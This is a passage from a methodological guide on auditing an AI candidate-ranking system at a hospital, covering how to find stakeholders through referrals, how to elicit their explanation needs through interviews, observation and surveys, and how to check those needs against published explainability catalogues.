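Roles are more useful to the auditor than names. A recruiter may well have heard that some nurses who trained abroad decided against applying, but may not be able to name one.

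The auditor should also ask for names from people whom the working rule keeps off the list. The temporary staffing agency isn't on it, for example, but its staff talk to nurses every day and may know several whom the hospital turned down.

The notes from these conversations contain personal data about people who may never have heard of the audit, so the GDPR applies to the auditor too. With applicants, it is probably best for the respondent to pass on an invitation and let the other person decide whether to get in touch.

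The stopping rule in step 5 is practical. A round that adds no new roles shows only that the people asked have run out of suggestions. Estimating statistically how many groups are still missing requires several lists made independently.

### The test at University College London

The best-known test of the method is *StakeNet* (Lim, Quercia and Finkelstein, 2010). University College London had merged several access systems, including those for its library and fitness centre, into a single card for 30,000 users. The researchers surveyed and interviewed 68 stakeholders of this project, asked them to recommend other people and roles, and used the recommendations to rank all the stakeholders.

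The new card had been in use for two years when the study began, so Lim could compare the results with what had happened. Lim compiled a reference list from the complete project records and interviews with those involved. The list contained 85 people, according to Shape of Code's *Prioritizing project stakeholders using social network metrics* (2013), which reanalyses Lim's raw data.

*StakeNet* reports high recall for both people and roles, meaning that the referrals found a large share of the reference list. They also identified a critical role that the project had overlooked, an omission that had significantly affected the project's success. This is encouraging for an auditor because it shows that people inside an organisation can know about a gap that the project's managers missed.

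Lim also tried a prepared list in place of the open question. Shape of Code gives these figures for the two versions:

| | Open question | Prepared list |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 22 names and 28 roles | 50 names from project records, mixed with other staff as decoys |
| Task | Name stakeholders and score them | Mark the stakeholders on the list and score them, with the option of adding names |
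| People found | 127 | 76 |
| Roles found | 70 | 39 |

The 76 people from the prepared list could include at most 89% of the 85 people on the reference list. The open question wasn't limited in this way, but at least 42 of its 127 names weren't on the reference list. Some of those people probably had little to do with the project, though in an audit the working rule would remove them.

The open question went through four rounds of referrals, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the wording and how much from asking more people. Still, the difference is another reason for the hospital's auditor not to show interviewees the draft list.

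Shape of Code notes that the reference list and the referral data each lacked roles that the other included.

Two of the researchers, Lim and Finkelstein (2012), then extended the method from people to their needs in *StakeRare*. They asked stakeholders to rate an initial list of requirements for the same card. Software then suggested further requirements to each person through collaborative filtering, the technique online shops use to recommend products. For example, if two recruiters rated most needs alike and one also wanted to see the original CV, the software would suggest that need to the other. With data from 87 stakeholders, the method produced a more complete and better prioritised list than the project's own method had, in much less time.

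The hospital's auditor could borrow the suggestions, but not the way Lim and Finkelstein set priorities. They weighted each person's ratings by that person's influence on the project. Rejected applicants have no influence on the hospital's system, so a need that only they have would rank last.

### How recommendations become a ranking

The simplest way to rank people is to count how many others name them. Most network measures also depend on who names them, or on a person's position between others in the network. PageRank, which Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed to rank web pages, gives more weight to a recommendation from a highly ranked person.

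Suppose five people at the hospital answer the auditor's question, and each starts with 20 points. In every round, they divide all their points equally among the people they named. After many rounds, the totals settle down:

| Person | Names | Named by | Points after one round | Final points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of personnel | Project manager, ward manager | Recruiter, project manager | 30 | 36 |
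| Recruiter | Head of personnel | Project manager, ward manager, nurse | 50 | 27 |
| Vendor's project manager | Head of personnel, recruiter | Head of personnel | 10 | 18 |
| Ward manager | Recruiter | Head of personnel | 10 | 18 |
| Rejected nurse | Recruiter | Nobody | 0 | 0 |

The recruiter has the most recommendations, but the head of personnel comes out on top because the recruiter passes on all of those points to one person. The nurse gives away 20 points in the first round and never gets any back. (PageRank proper also hands everyone a small fixed share in each round. With the usual setting, the nurse would finish with 3 points, still in last place.)

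The nurse is last because nobody at the hospital knows the nurse. The calculation is correct, and the result is a reasonable ranking of who matters to the people we asked, but it doesn't measure how badly each person needs an explanation. Scores from 1 to 10 wouldn't help, since a person whom nobody names doesn't get a score.

In the London data, the rankings agreed fairly well with the reference list. Shape of Code calculated correlations between about 0.5 and 0.7 for the various measures, where 1 would mean the same order of roles. The margin of error was around 0.2 either way, so the data can't show which measure is best. The calculation left out every role that appeared in only one of the two lists, so a ranking wasn't penalised for missing a role.

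More importantly, the reference list ranked people by their influence on the project, so a network measure that reproduces this order identifies influential people. An auditor deciding whom to include should ignore influence, and should therefore keep the names and roles but discard the ranking. If the auditor does calculate a ranking, its best use may be to flag the people at the bottom, whom the hospital is most likely to forget.

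### How far the evidence goes

The study covers one project at one university, and some later work relies on the same data. *SAFFRON* (2018), for instance, is a method for predicting how stakeholders would rate requirements, and it was tested on the same London data.

*Using Web 2.0 for Stakeholder Analysis* (Lim, Damian and colleagues, 2013) describes the use of StakeSource, an online tool that collects referrals, outside AI auditing. The study covered ten projects at six organisations in the UK, Japan, Australia and Canada, with more than 600 stakeholders. The tool produced valuable information in some projects, but in others too few people responded for it to be useful. The results depended largely on whether people had a reason to share what they knew.

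The chapter also cites a study of online surveys in which the response rate varied from 9% to 31%, depending on the design. At those rates, a starting set of 22 people would yield two to seven replies, so the hospital's auditor would do better to phone people than to send them a form.

In *A systematic literature review of stakeholder identification methods in requirements elicitation*, Pacheco and Garcia (2012) went through about 980 references and kept 47 studies. They found few methods, with no common structure, and most of the studies hadn't validated what they proposed. Some only listed possible stakeholders, and not all considered how to tell when the stakeholders found are sufficient for the project. Only two dealt with the consequences of identifying stakeholders incorrectly. Pacheco and Garcia classified 90% of the studies as empirical, but they based this on the studies' own descriptions.

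Ten years later, Müller, Hussain and Grundy made an exploratory search of the literature in *So who is impacted anyway* (2022) and concluded that little had changed. *Stakeholder identification overview and challenges in requirements engineering prospective* (2022) also reports a lack of methods and a shortage of research. StakeNet's comparison with a reference list is therefore unusually good evidence for this field, though it wouldn't count as much in most others.

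### People whom nobody inside can name

Referrals tend to stay within one group because people name those they deal with. A recruiter names the IT department, the IT department names the vendor, and the vendor names the head of personnel, who was in the starting set. After three rounds the auditor has a long list and may think it is complete. Respondents can also leave people out on purpose. The head of personnel might not mention an applicant who has threatened to sue.

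Müller and colleagues interviewed seven software professionals about how they find indirect stakeholders. The methods they mentioned included referrals, brainstorming and user stories. None of these methods is designed for indirect stakeholders, and the researchers point out that interviews with known stakeholders may never reveal them. One participant thought involving indirect stakeholders was often unrealistic within a project's constraints and that governments should protect them, but conceded that some communities have no strong representation. The study had only seven participants, so it can't show how common these practices and views are.

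The London study doesn't show how well referrals find outsiders, because its reference list came from project records and interviews with people involved. Suppose the new card made it harder for visitors to enter the library, but neither the records nor the interviewees mentioned visitors. They would be missing from both the referrals and the reference list, so their omission wouldn't lower recall.

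Shape of Code adds that the answers probably contain some hindsight, because by then everyone knew who had mattered to the project. This is less of a problem for an auditor than for a software team starting a project. The hospital's system is already in use, so its recruiters also know who has complained and which department has caused delays. But hindsight only helps with problems somebody has noticed, and nobody at the hospital has noticed the misread diploma.

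### Starting from several separate groups

The most effective remedy is probably to start with several people who don't know one another. *Stakeholder-driven research in the European Climate and Energy Modelling Forum* (2024) describes a modest version of this. The project's partners suggested people to invite to workshops, and the invitees could suggest others. To reach beyond the partners' contacts, the organisers also posted open questionnaires on LinkedIn and X, and recorded 4,000 interactions with the questionnaires on LinkedIn. Another option they mention is to set criteria in advance for the kinds of people the group must include.

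The hospital's auditor could combine all of this. An open questionnaire alone wouldn't be enough, since it mostly reaches people who use the platform and are already interested in the subject. Here are four starting sets, with the people each might plausibly lead to:

| Starting set | How the auditor reaches it | Whom its members might name |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters and the head of personnel | Staff directory | IT staff, ward managers, the vendor |
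| Rejected applicants | The hospital forwards an invitation to a random selection, with extra places for people with foreign diplomas | Friends who also applied, whoever helped them with the application |
| Advisers who help nurses from abroad find work | Advice centres and language schools | Nurses who decided not to apply, the office that recognises foreign diplomas |
| The nursing association and an equality body | Public contact details | Lawyers, people who complained about other employers |

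The auditor doesn't need referrals to find the first members of the second row. The hospital has a record of every applicant, so the auditor can select some at random instead of hearing only from people someone remembers. Referrals are more valuable for groups without records, especially people who never apply because software will rank them. That group's place on the list is still provisional. An adviser might say that two clients decided not to apply to the hospital after online forms at other employers kept rejecting their diplomas. If one of those clients agrees to talk, the auditor can confirm that the group exists.

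Recruiters would probably not have led the auditor to that adviser, no matter how many rounds the auditor ran. A different question might help a little, such as "Who would disagree with you about how well the ranking works?"

The auditor should plan the same number of rounds for each starting set. Otherwise hospital staff, who are easy to reach during working hours, will take up most of the auditor's time. It also helps to note which starting set each name came from. If the association's first suggestion is a works council member whom the head of personnel also named, the two sets are less separate than they looked, and the auditor may need another starting set.

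Some people will still have no connection to anyone in the four sets. *Best practices for software maturity improvement* (Walter, Marovic and colleagues, 2020) advises software teams at GÉANT, which runs a research network across Europe, to publish their list of stakeholders and update it regularly. The hospital shouldn't publish applicants' names, but it could put the list of roles on its jobs page, with a contact address for anyone who thinks a group is missing.

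## Collecting needs from the people themselves

Once the auditor has people to talk to, elicitation can begin, which means drawing out their needs through interviews, surveys, group discussions or observation. Opening with the obvious question, "What explanation do you want?", produces answers of little use. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes two reasons for this. The first is hypothetical bias, which means that people answer unreliably about situations they only imagine. The second is the "why-not mentality", which means that people tend to say yes when asked whether they want an explanation, because they see no downside.

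*How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (Klünder et al., 2025) cites earlier research in which explanations made software harder to use, caused stress and took more mental effort. A recruiter may agree in a meeting to a paragraph of reasons for every candidate, then never read one on a busy day.

People can also be wrong about which explanation helps them. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared explanations that show the influence of each feature with explanations that show similar examples. Of the 11 participants who preferred feature-based explanations, seven made better decisions with the examples. The group is small, but the result is a good reason not to treat a recruiter's preference for the factor list as proof that the list works.

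Even the word "explanation" causes trouble. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) asked eight practitioners at the vehicle manufacturer Daimler Truck to work out explainability requirements for a driver-assistance feature. The participants formed three groups, which used interviews, brainstorming or task analysis, and thought aloud as they worked. They then changed groups to write the requirements down, and finally to check them.

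The participants had no shared idea of what an explanation was. A few people dominated the brainstorming group, and its discussion drifted to familiar properties of the system. The task analysis group couldn't tell where in the workflow an explanation belonged. The confusion continued into the final step, where participants often discussed the wording of a requirement and lost sight of whether an explanation would help anybody. These findings are preliminary, and all eight participants were engineers or researchers, with no drivers. But if people who work on AI projects can't agree on what an explanation is, nurses and recruiters probably won't either.

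*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) describes a method in which an interviewer asks people which questions the AI would have to answer to be useful and trustworthy. The interviewer then asks why they want to know and what sort of answer they expect. The researchers tried this with nine doctors and research nurses, for a system that predicts adverse events in health care. The number and variety of their questions depended on their experience with AI, so a rejected applicant who asks only one question may still have several needs.

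To deal with the why-not mentality, an interviewer can make people choose. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, had 1,919 job seekers in the United States make eight choices each between two hiring systems. The researchers varied the features of the systems at random, which let them estimate how much each feature raised the chance that people chose a system:

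| Feature | Rise in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections of qualified applicants cut from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 |
| A human reviews the case after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Job seekers evidently want an explanation even when they have to trade it off against other things, though they valued it less than half as much as a human decision-maker. They also didn't value a human review more when the system made more mistakes, so the hospital couldn't assume that applicants would stop caring about an appeal if the ranking became more accurate. But these choices were hypothetical, and the experiment never specified what a "meaningful explanation" contained. An auditor can use this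 method to find out how much people care about an explanation, but needs other methods to find out what it should contain.

### Scenarios, observation, prototypes and complaints

A scenario gives people something specific to react to. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, describe an earlier study in which they presented scenarios to 16 stakeholders in safety-critical nuclear settings. They asked what information these people would want and compared the answers with how people explain things. The article doesn't report in detail what the stakeholders wanted, so the main result so far is the method.

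The article's example of a robot that patrols a nuclear waste store suggests two kinds of question to listen for. An operator asks why the robot went to one place instead of another, and a safety inspector asks why it can't go to a place too close to a storage drum. At the hospital, the first kind might be "Why did this applicant rank below that one?" and the second "Why can't anyone with this diploma get into the top twenty?"

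Luckcuck and colleagues also mention vignettes, short stories that raise an ethical problem without asking about it directly. They are useful when people would rather give a respectable answer than a true one. Few recruiters will admit that they follow the ranking blindly, but they may talk freely about why a recruiter in a story does.

The auditor can also build up the explanation in steps. Ziethmann, Stieler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a framework for interdisciplinary studies in explainable artificial intelligence*, did this with a heart-monitoring device that uses AI to suggest a diagnosis. They held one focus group with medical professionals and another with developers. Participants first saw only the diagnosis. Next they saw how certain the AI was, with the relevant parts of the recording in colour. Finally, they saw five more recordings with the same diagnosis, a second colour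 marking evidence against that diagnosis, and bar charts. Each group discussed each step for about 20 minutes.

The medical professionals wanted to know how the AI had reached its diagnosis and what data it had learned from. They also wanted an uncluttered display, and considered most of the material in the last step redundant in an emergency but helpful for training. The developers also asked about training data, and only they brought up legal standards. Neither group said much about bias. Ziethmann and colleagues suggest that direct involvement may narrow people's view. If so, the hospital's auditor can't rely on recruiters to bring up foreign diplomas.

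Some needs appear only when people work with the real system. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2025), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, spent 18 months following a Norwegian team whose AI system predicts from short videos whether an infant is at risk of cerebral palsy. The study covered three clinicians and nine infants and included 73 hours of observation in the clinic. The team first asked the clinicians what explanations they would need. The clinicians couldn't say, even when they saw mock-ups, because they had no experience with AI and were thinking about their patients.

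The team then showed the clinicians predictions without explanations and waited for questions. For the first infant, the clinicians agreed with the system and shrugged. For the second, they were slightly worried, but the system put the risk at 1%. One clinician asked whether she could see what the model had seen in the video. Soon afterwards, the developers watched the clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying a ten-second clip, almost without speaking. The developers built a graph of the predicted risk for every five seconds of video, so that the clinicians could replay the suspicious moments and judge for themselves.

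The developers had expected requests for technical details of the model, but the clinicians needed a way to compare its output with their own judgement. When the system later put an infant's risk at 76%, the clinicians, who considered the risk low, watched the video again. They kept to their view but decided to follow the child more closely.

The study covered one clinic, and two of its co-authors were also informants. Sporsem and colleagues warn that the graph might give clinicians an illusion of understanding, since they may assume the model reasons as they do. An auditor would have to test for that separately. The more general lesson is to look for cases where people disagree with the system, because they seem to have few questions about a system that agrees with them. The hospital's auditor could pick old applications that the recruiters and the system ranked very differently.

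Complaints and support requests come from real situations, without any prompting from a researcher. Klünder and colleagues list app store reviews, emails to support and help-desk queries as sources of explanation needs. (Researchers have also tried to detect such needs from biometric data, but according to Obaidi and colleagues the signals aren't reliable yet.)

At the hospital, the auditor might use the methods like this:

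| Method | What the auditor does | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Describes a nurse whose diploma the system misread, and asks what people would want to know | Questions about problems they haven't met | What they would do under time pressure |
| Observation | Sits beside recruiters while they work through a ranking | Habits they don't notice, such as never opening the 21st file | Whatever happens elsewhere, such as an applicant reading the rejection at home |
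| Prototype | Shows applicants the present rejection text and one that mentions the diploma | Whether the new text lets them spot the mistake | Needs that neither text addresses |
| Complaints and support requests | Reads emails, tickets and notes of calls | Real problems in people's own words | People who saw nothing to complain about |

### What each method yields for the time it takes

Klünder and colleagues compared interviews, focus groups and a survey at a large German IT consulting company, whose staff used a web-based program for personnel management. They held 18 interviews and two focus groups of six people, and received 188 valid survey responses. Participants got an introduction to the software and could use it for three minutes before saying what they would like it to explain.

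The study also tested when to show people a taxonomy of needs, a list of the kinds of things software might have to explain. One focus group and nine interviewees saw it from the start. The other focus group, the other nine interviewees and everyone in the survey first answered without it, then saw it and added to their answers.

The study reports the total time that each method took, so it's possible to work out the number of distinct needs per hour. For focus groups and interviews, the hours include the moderator's time as well as the participants':

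| Method | Taxonomy | People | Distinct needs | Needs per person | Needs per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus group | Not yet shown | 6 | 19 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| Focus group | Shown from the start | 6 | 23 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Focus group | Shown late | 6 | 27 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Interviews | Not yet shown | 9 | 96 | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Interviews | Shown from the start | 9 | 105 | 11.7 | 10.1 |
| Interviews | Shown late | 9 | 133 | 14.8 | 11.5 |
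| Survey | Not yet shown | 188 | 327 | 1.7 | 9.2 |
| Survey | Shown late | 188 | 364 | 1.9 | 9.3 |

Klünder and colleagues recommend asking people open questions first, so that the taxonomy's categories don't limit their answers, and then showing them the taxonomy to remind them of anything they forgot. Interviews that introduced the taxonomy late produced 27% more needs per person than those that introduced it early.

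Much of this advantage disappears once time is taken into account. Per hour, the late taxonomy beat the early one by only 13%. With nine different people on each side and no significance tests, a difference of that size could easily be chance. The most productive hours were those without any taxonomy. Showing it late added 37 needs to the interviews in about four extra hours, or roughly nine an hour, compared with almost 13 an hour in the open phase. (The late figures include the open answers of the same people, so they could only go up.)

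Even so, the hospital's auditor should probably follow the advice, because rejected applicants who are willing to talk will be scarcer than the auditor's time. Seeing the taxonomy also led interviewees to raise three needs about security or privacy, a subject none of the nine had mentioned when answering open-ended questions.

Focus groups look unproductive in the table partly because an hour with six participants and a moderator counts as seven hours. If an auditor counts only their own time, the group that saw the taxonomy late produced needs at about the same rate as the interviews, with 27 in a little over an hour.

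The average of 1.9 overstates how well the survey worked, because it covers only people who reported a need. Of the 895 people who started the survey, 277 finished, and the researchers then removed nonsensical answers and answers such as "I have no needs". Many of those who didn't finish quit after the questions about software use or the introduction to explainability, so a survey of applicants should be short and leave out the theory. The needs found with the three methods mostly differed, which is a reason to use more than one method.

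One engineer did most of the sorting that decided which needs counted as distinct, and the study didn't measure whether a second person would have sorted them the same way. A more serious limit for an auditor is that every participant worked for the same company and was talking about the same personnel program, so the study provides no evidence about how to interview applicants, regulators or any other class of stakeholder.

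Sporsem and colleagues found that direct questions failed, and they note the tension with the German finding that interviews were the most efficient method. Two differences between the studies could explain this. The German study compared interviews only with surveys and focus groups, not with observation. Its participants were also discussing ordinary office software they had just tried, while the Norwegian clinicians had to imagine an AI system they had never used. Interviews may therefore work well with recruiters, provided that they have the ranking on the screen in front of them.

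### People who are hard to reach

Researchers in these studies never interviewed anyone about a decision that an AI system had made about them. The American job seekers came closest, but they were choosing between imaginary systems.

Rejected applicants have little reason to help the hospital that turned them down, and those who want to apply again may worry about seeming difficult. The auditor can offer to pay them, call in the evening, use an interpreter and keep their names from the recruiters. People who agree to take part will still differ from those who don't. The angriest applicants or those who still hope for a job may be overrepresented, so the auditor should note how many people declined.

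Applicants can also want different things from the same text. The nurse wants to contest a mistake. *Let's Get You Hired* (2025), which presents a system that explains hiring decisions to job seekers, argues that applicants often need individual feedback to improve their CVs and acquire relevant skills. An interviewer who asks only about fairness would miss this need.

For trainees under 18, the auditor needs the parents' consent and the young person's own agreement. The auditor should still interview the trainee rather than rely on the parents, because a parent might want to know whether to complain, while the trainee wants to know whether it's worth applying again next year. It's better to show a 16-year-old the rejection text and ask what it means than to ask about explanations in general. A small group may also be less intimidating, and Ziethmann and colleagues point out that focus groups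 suit people who can't read or write, or who don't like being interviewed alone. None of the studies above tried their methods on children, so the auditor should do a trial run.

Many rejected applicants don't know that software ranked them, because the text about better-matched candidates doesn't mention it. The auditor can't ask them what they need to know about the system without revealing that it exists. The auditor should therefore first ask what they think happened, then tell them about the ranking, and then ask what they would like to know. Someone might first guess that the post had gone to an internal candidate and, after learning about the ranking, wonder whether the software had understood their diploma. The auditor should get the hospital's written agreement to this disclosure before the first interview, because some applicants will then request their data.

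If the auditor can't reach enough people directly, somebody else may have to speak for them. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) observes that work on participation in AI tends to concentrate on how to involve people more than on whom to involve. It usually works with one group close to the project, such as end users, community organisers or domain experts. The choice matters, because each substitute knows different things:

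| Route | What it offers | Main weakness | Best use at the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recruitment | First-hand accounts of what people understood and needed | Few people respond, and they may be untypical | Rejected applicants, including those trained abroad |
| Advocacy groups | Knowledge of many cases, and less fear of the employer | They mostly hear from people who sought help, and have their own priorities | Patterns that no single applicant can see |
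| Worker representatives | Legal standing and access to management | They represent employees, not outside applicants | Recruiters, and staff who apply for promotion |
| Expert proxies | Quick answers, and knowledge of law, diplomas or technology | They guess what other people need | Facts, such as what a foreign diploma covers |

Some direct evidence shows how badly proxies can guess. The developers in Norway assumed that clinicians wanted the same things they did, and one admitted that the team had never asked. In the German focus groups on the heart monitor, developers speculated that the additional recordings might confuse patients, but no patient was there to confirm it. An auditor should therefore treat a need suggested by a proxy as a question to put to the people concerned. If nobody from the group is available, the auditor can keep the need on the list and note who suggested it.

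### Whether consultation changes anything

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, studied how companies involve stakeholders in practice. They first read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD and Amnesty International, to find out what involvement is supposed to achieve. The aims included giving affected communities more power over decisions, anticipating risks and allowing public scrutiny. The researchers then surveyed 130 people who develop AI commercially and interviewed ten of them.

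In practice, companies involved stakeholders mainly for commercial reasons, such as value to the customer and compliance with the law. Kallina and colleagues conclude that these practices do little to further the guidance's aims. Most survey participants came from an online research panel, so the study doesn't give a precise picture of the industry, but its result fits the incentives in the hospital case. The vendor's customers are hospitals, so any user research it has done probably covers recruiters but not applicants. If the vendor claims to have consulted stakeholders, the auditor should ask who they were and what changed as a result.

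Critics argue that consultation can become "participation washing", which *ONION* (2025) describes as superficial participation that satisfies legal or public relations requirements without meaningful involvement. *RelAItionship Building* (2025) cites the criticism that participatory methods can benefit designers at the participants' expense and manufacture consent for undemocratic decisions. *Participatory AI* (2025) cites evidence for at least part of this criticism, a review of recent research in which most projects informed or consulted people and few shared control with them.

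*Participatory AI* responds that participation should be built into every stage of an AI system's life instead of added on. That is good advice for the hospital's next purchase, but too late for an audit of a system already in use. Interviewing applicants during the audit won't give them a say in the decision to buy the system, which the hospital made without them.

Consultation can be useful to an audit even when participants don't share power over the decisions. The nurse's account of the rejection text is evidence about that text, whoever makes the final decision. The critics' point applies to how the hospital uses the interviews afterwards, since it could announce that it had "consulted applicants" and imply that they approved of the ranking. To make this harder, the auditor can state in the report that taking part did not mean agreeing, list the needs that the hospital declined to meet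 and its reasons, and send the participants a summary.

### An interview plan for the hospital

The plan below starts with 40 people, and the auditor adds more wherever the last few interviews still produced new needs.

| Group | People | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 6 | Half a day of observation each, then an interview at the screen |
| Ward managers | 3 | Interview about a shortlist they have used |
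| Staff who answer applicants' calls | 2 | Interview, after the auditor has read their notes |
| Rejected applicants | 16, half of them trained abroad | Individual interviews by phone or video |
| Rejected applicants for traineeships, under 18 | 5 | One small group |
| Nurses who decided not to apply | 3, found through advisers | Interview about a draft paragraph for the job advertisement |
| Nursing association, equality body, works council | 1 from each | Interview about patterns across cases |
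| Engineers at the vendor and the CV-reading company | 1 from each | Interview about how they learn of mistakes |

With recruiters, the auditor uses files from finished recruitments, so the exercise can't harm anyone's application. The recruiters choose whom they would invite before seeing the ranking. The auditor then shows them the ranking without the factors, as the Norwegian team did with its bare predictions, and writes down every question they ask. At least one of the files should contain a misread diploma.

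An interview with a rejected applicant takes about 45 minutes and goes in this order:

1. "Tell me about your application. What did you do when you got the answer?" The auditor doesn't mention explanations or software.
2. The applicant rereads the rejection text. "What do you think happened? What would you still like to know?"
3. The auditor says that software ranked the applications and describes what the recruiters did with the ranking. "What questions do you have now? What would you do with the answers?"
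4. The applicant reads two other versions of the text, about an invented candidate. One names the main factors, and the other describes what would have changed the result. After each, the auditor asks what went wrong with that application, which tests understanding instead of taste.
5. "You can have a short answer today or a detailed one in three weeks. Which would you choose, and why?" This makes a cost visible.
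6. The applicant looks through a list of common kinds of needs. "Is there anything here that matters to you and that we haven't talked about?"
7. "Who else should I talk to?" The auditor also asks whether the applicant would like to see the results.

The auditor records each need in the person's own words and the step at which it came up. An applicant who raises a need in step 2 does so without prompting. A need that comes up only in step 6 may partly reflect the why-not mentality, so the auditor should ask for an occasion when meeting it would have made a difference.

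After the interviews, the auditor can send a short survey to a larger group of rejected applicants. It should include the rejection text, one open question about what they would still like to know, and a box to tick for "nothing". The auditor should count the people who tick that box, since leaving them out would make the need for explanations look more widespread than it is.

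## Checking the needs against published catalogues

By the end of the interviews, the hospital's auditor might have recorded a hundred needs in people's own words. The list will still lack any needs that never came up because the auditor didn't ask about them. After the open questions, the auditor can look for these by going through published catalogues of desiderata and explanation needs and asking whether each entry matters to anyone at the hospital.

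### Four catalogues and where their entries come from

The most convenient catalogue to start with is the list by Langer and colleagues, who took 29 desiderata from more than 100 publications that call for explainable AI. They describe each desideratum in one line and link it to at least one of their five stakeholder classes. For example, they link fairness to affected parties and regulators, and accountability to regulators alone.

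In *Exploring Explainability*, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) also worked from the literature. They found 104 papers by searching and another 125 by following references. From these they extracted 57 quality aspects, properties such as safety or ease of maintenance, and marked whether explanations help or harm each one. Seven requirements engineers judged the effects without seeing these marks, then compared their answers with the literature.

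The best reason to use this catalogue is that it includes the harmful effects of explanations, which can expose trade secrets, reveal personal data, slow a system down or distract people at a critical moment. The vendor's wish to protect its trade secrets belongs on the auditor's list, even though it is a reason to withhold some explanations and the auditor will later have to weigh it against other needs. The catalogue also includes auditability and decision justification, which aren't among the 29 desiderata. Timo Speith co-wrote both papers, so an entry that appears in both does not count as two independent findings.

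Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, express needs as questions that a user might ask. They started from the explanation methods that already existed and worked out which questions each could answer, with help from earlier lists of user questions. This gave them nine types. Three ask about the system's training data, its output and its performance, and a fourth asks how it works overall. The other five concern individual results:

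- Why did the system give this result?
- Why didn't it give a different one?
- What would it do if the input changed?
- What would have to change to get a different result?
- What could change without affecting the result?

They then interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM and collected 170 questions that users ask. The nine types covered 124 of them. Of the rest, 22 were too specific to one product to be useful elsewhere, and the other 24 led to new entries, such as what a term means, how the system changes over time and what results other people got.

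This evidence is second-hand, because the designers were speaking for users. They recalled only three user questions about what would happen if something changed. But Liao and colleagues note that demand for explanations that answer such questions may grow once people know they exist, and the Court of Justice suggested that an explanation of this kind might be enough for someone refused a contract. The auditor shouldn't conclude from applicants' silence that they have no use for one.

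A question bank is also easy to put into practice. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* maps the questions to techniques that can answer them, which helps when the auditor talks to the vendor's engineers. Winikoff and colleagues turn similar questions into a checklist for assessing systems, and add an item on whether an explanation indicates how far it generalises. For example, an applicant might be told that a recognised diploma would have put them in 14th place, when this would hold only for that post and those competitors.

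For the fourth catalogue, *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*, Droste, Deters and colleagues (2024) asked 84 adults what had confused or frustrated them in the three programs they had used most recently. They chose this question because people who are asked directly whether they want an explanation may say yes simply because they see no reason to refuse. Three researchers found 315 needs in the answers and sorted them into five categories with 11 subcategories. Half of the needs concerned interaction, such as how to set up an e-mail filter. Only 4.8% concerned an algorithm, the subject of most research on explainable AI.

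An auditor focused on models can easily overlook the ordinary needs in this taxonomy, such as a recruiter's need to know where to find the original CV. Droste and colleagues built their categories from the same needs they then sorted into them, so the fact that every need fit doesn't show that the taxonomy is complete. Their participants also described software they used themselves, which makes the taxonomy a poor guide to the needs of people ranked by software.

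Here is how one entry from each catalogue might apply to the hospital:

| Catalogue | Entry | Question for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Langer and colleagues | Informed consent | Do applicants know, before they apply, that software will rank them? |
| Chazette and colleagues | Trade secrets | Which factors does the vendor refuse to disclose, and to whom? |
| Liao and colleagues | What could change without affecting the result? | Can an applicant find out that a further course would make no difference? |
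| Droste and colleagues | Terminology | Do recruiters know what "match score" on their screen means? |

### Building a coverage grid

The auditor can go through three of the catalogues as checklists, and use the 29 desiderata to build a coverage grid, a table with stakeholder classes as rows and desiderata as columns. Five classes and 29 desiderata give 145 cells. Each cell contains one of four entries:

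- a need that a stakeholder voiced, with a reference to the interview
- a need that the auditor inferred from a source, such as a law, a complaint or a contract
- "none", with a reason
- "not examined"

It's best to mark every cell "not examined" at the start. If the auditor left them blank instead, a combination nobody had considered would look the same as one the auditor had considered and ruled out.

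The five classes are too coarse for the hospital. A single row for affected parties would look well covered after 16 interviews, even though all of them were with rejected applicants. The auditor could divide that row into rejected applicants with local diplomas, rejected applicants trained abroad, rejected trainees, successful applicants and people who decided not to apply, which would give the grid nine rows and 261 cells. At two minutes a cell, filling it in would take about nine hours, plus the time for any new interviews.

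Here is a small part of the grid after the first round of interviews, with invented entries. To save space, it combines the three rows for rejected applicants:

| | Trust | Fairness | Privacy | Transferability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | Voiced: when to overrule the ranking | Voiced: whether it marks down part-time careers | Inferred from the access log: who sees how often they overrule it | None: they don't decide where the hospital uses the system |
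| Hospital management | Not examined | Inferred from the AI Act: which groups the ranking could harm | Inferred from the GDPR: what the vendor does with applicants' data | Inferred from the vendor's documentation: whether a model trained on other hospitals' staff works here |
| Rejected applicants | Voiced: whether a person read the application | Voiced: whether a foreign diploma counts like a local one | Voiced: how long the hospital keeps the application | None: their own result is what matters to them |
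| Successful applicants | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | None: they have already got the job |

The last row shows a gap in the interview plan. The draft list of stakeholders included successful applicants, but the auditor planned no interviews with them, probably because people who got the job seem to have nothing to ask.

For the privacy cell in this row, the auditor asks what the system reveals about people the hospital has hired. The IT department says the list of factors stays in a new employee's file, where the ward manager can open it. A nurse's new manager may therefore be able to read that a 14-month career break moved the nurse's application down. The auditor phones three recently hired nurses. None knew about the list, and two want to know what it contains and who can read it.

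The earlier interviews were unlikely to uncover this need, because recruiters don't see who opens the file later and rejected applicants don't have a personnel file. The need also illustrates the double effect that Chazette and colleagues found for privacy, since the information that helps recruiters understand the ranking exposes the nurse's history to somebody else. Telling the nurses which people can read the list would satisfy their desideratum epistemically, but only a change in access rights would satisfy it substantially.

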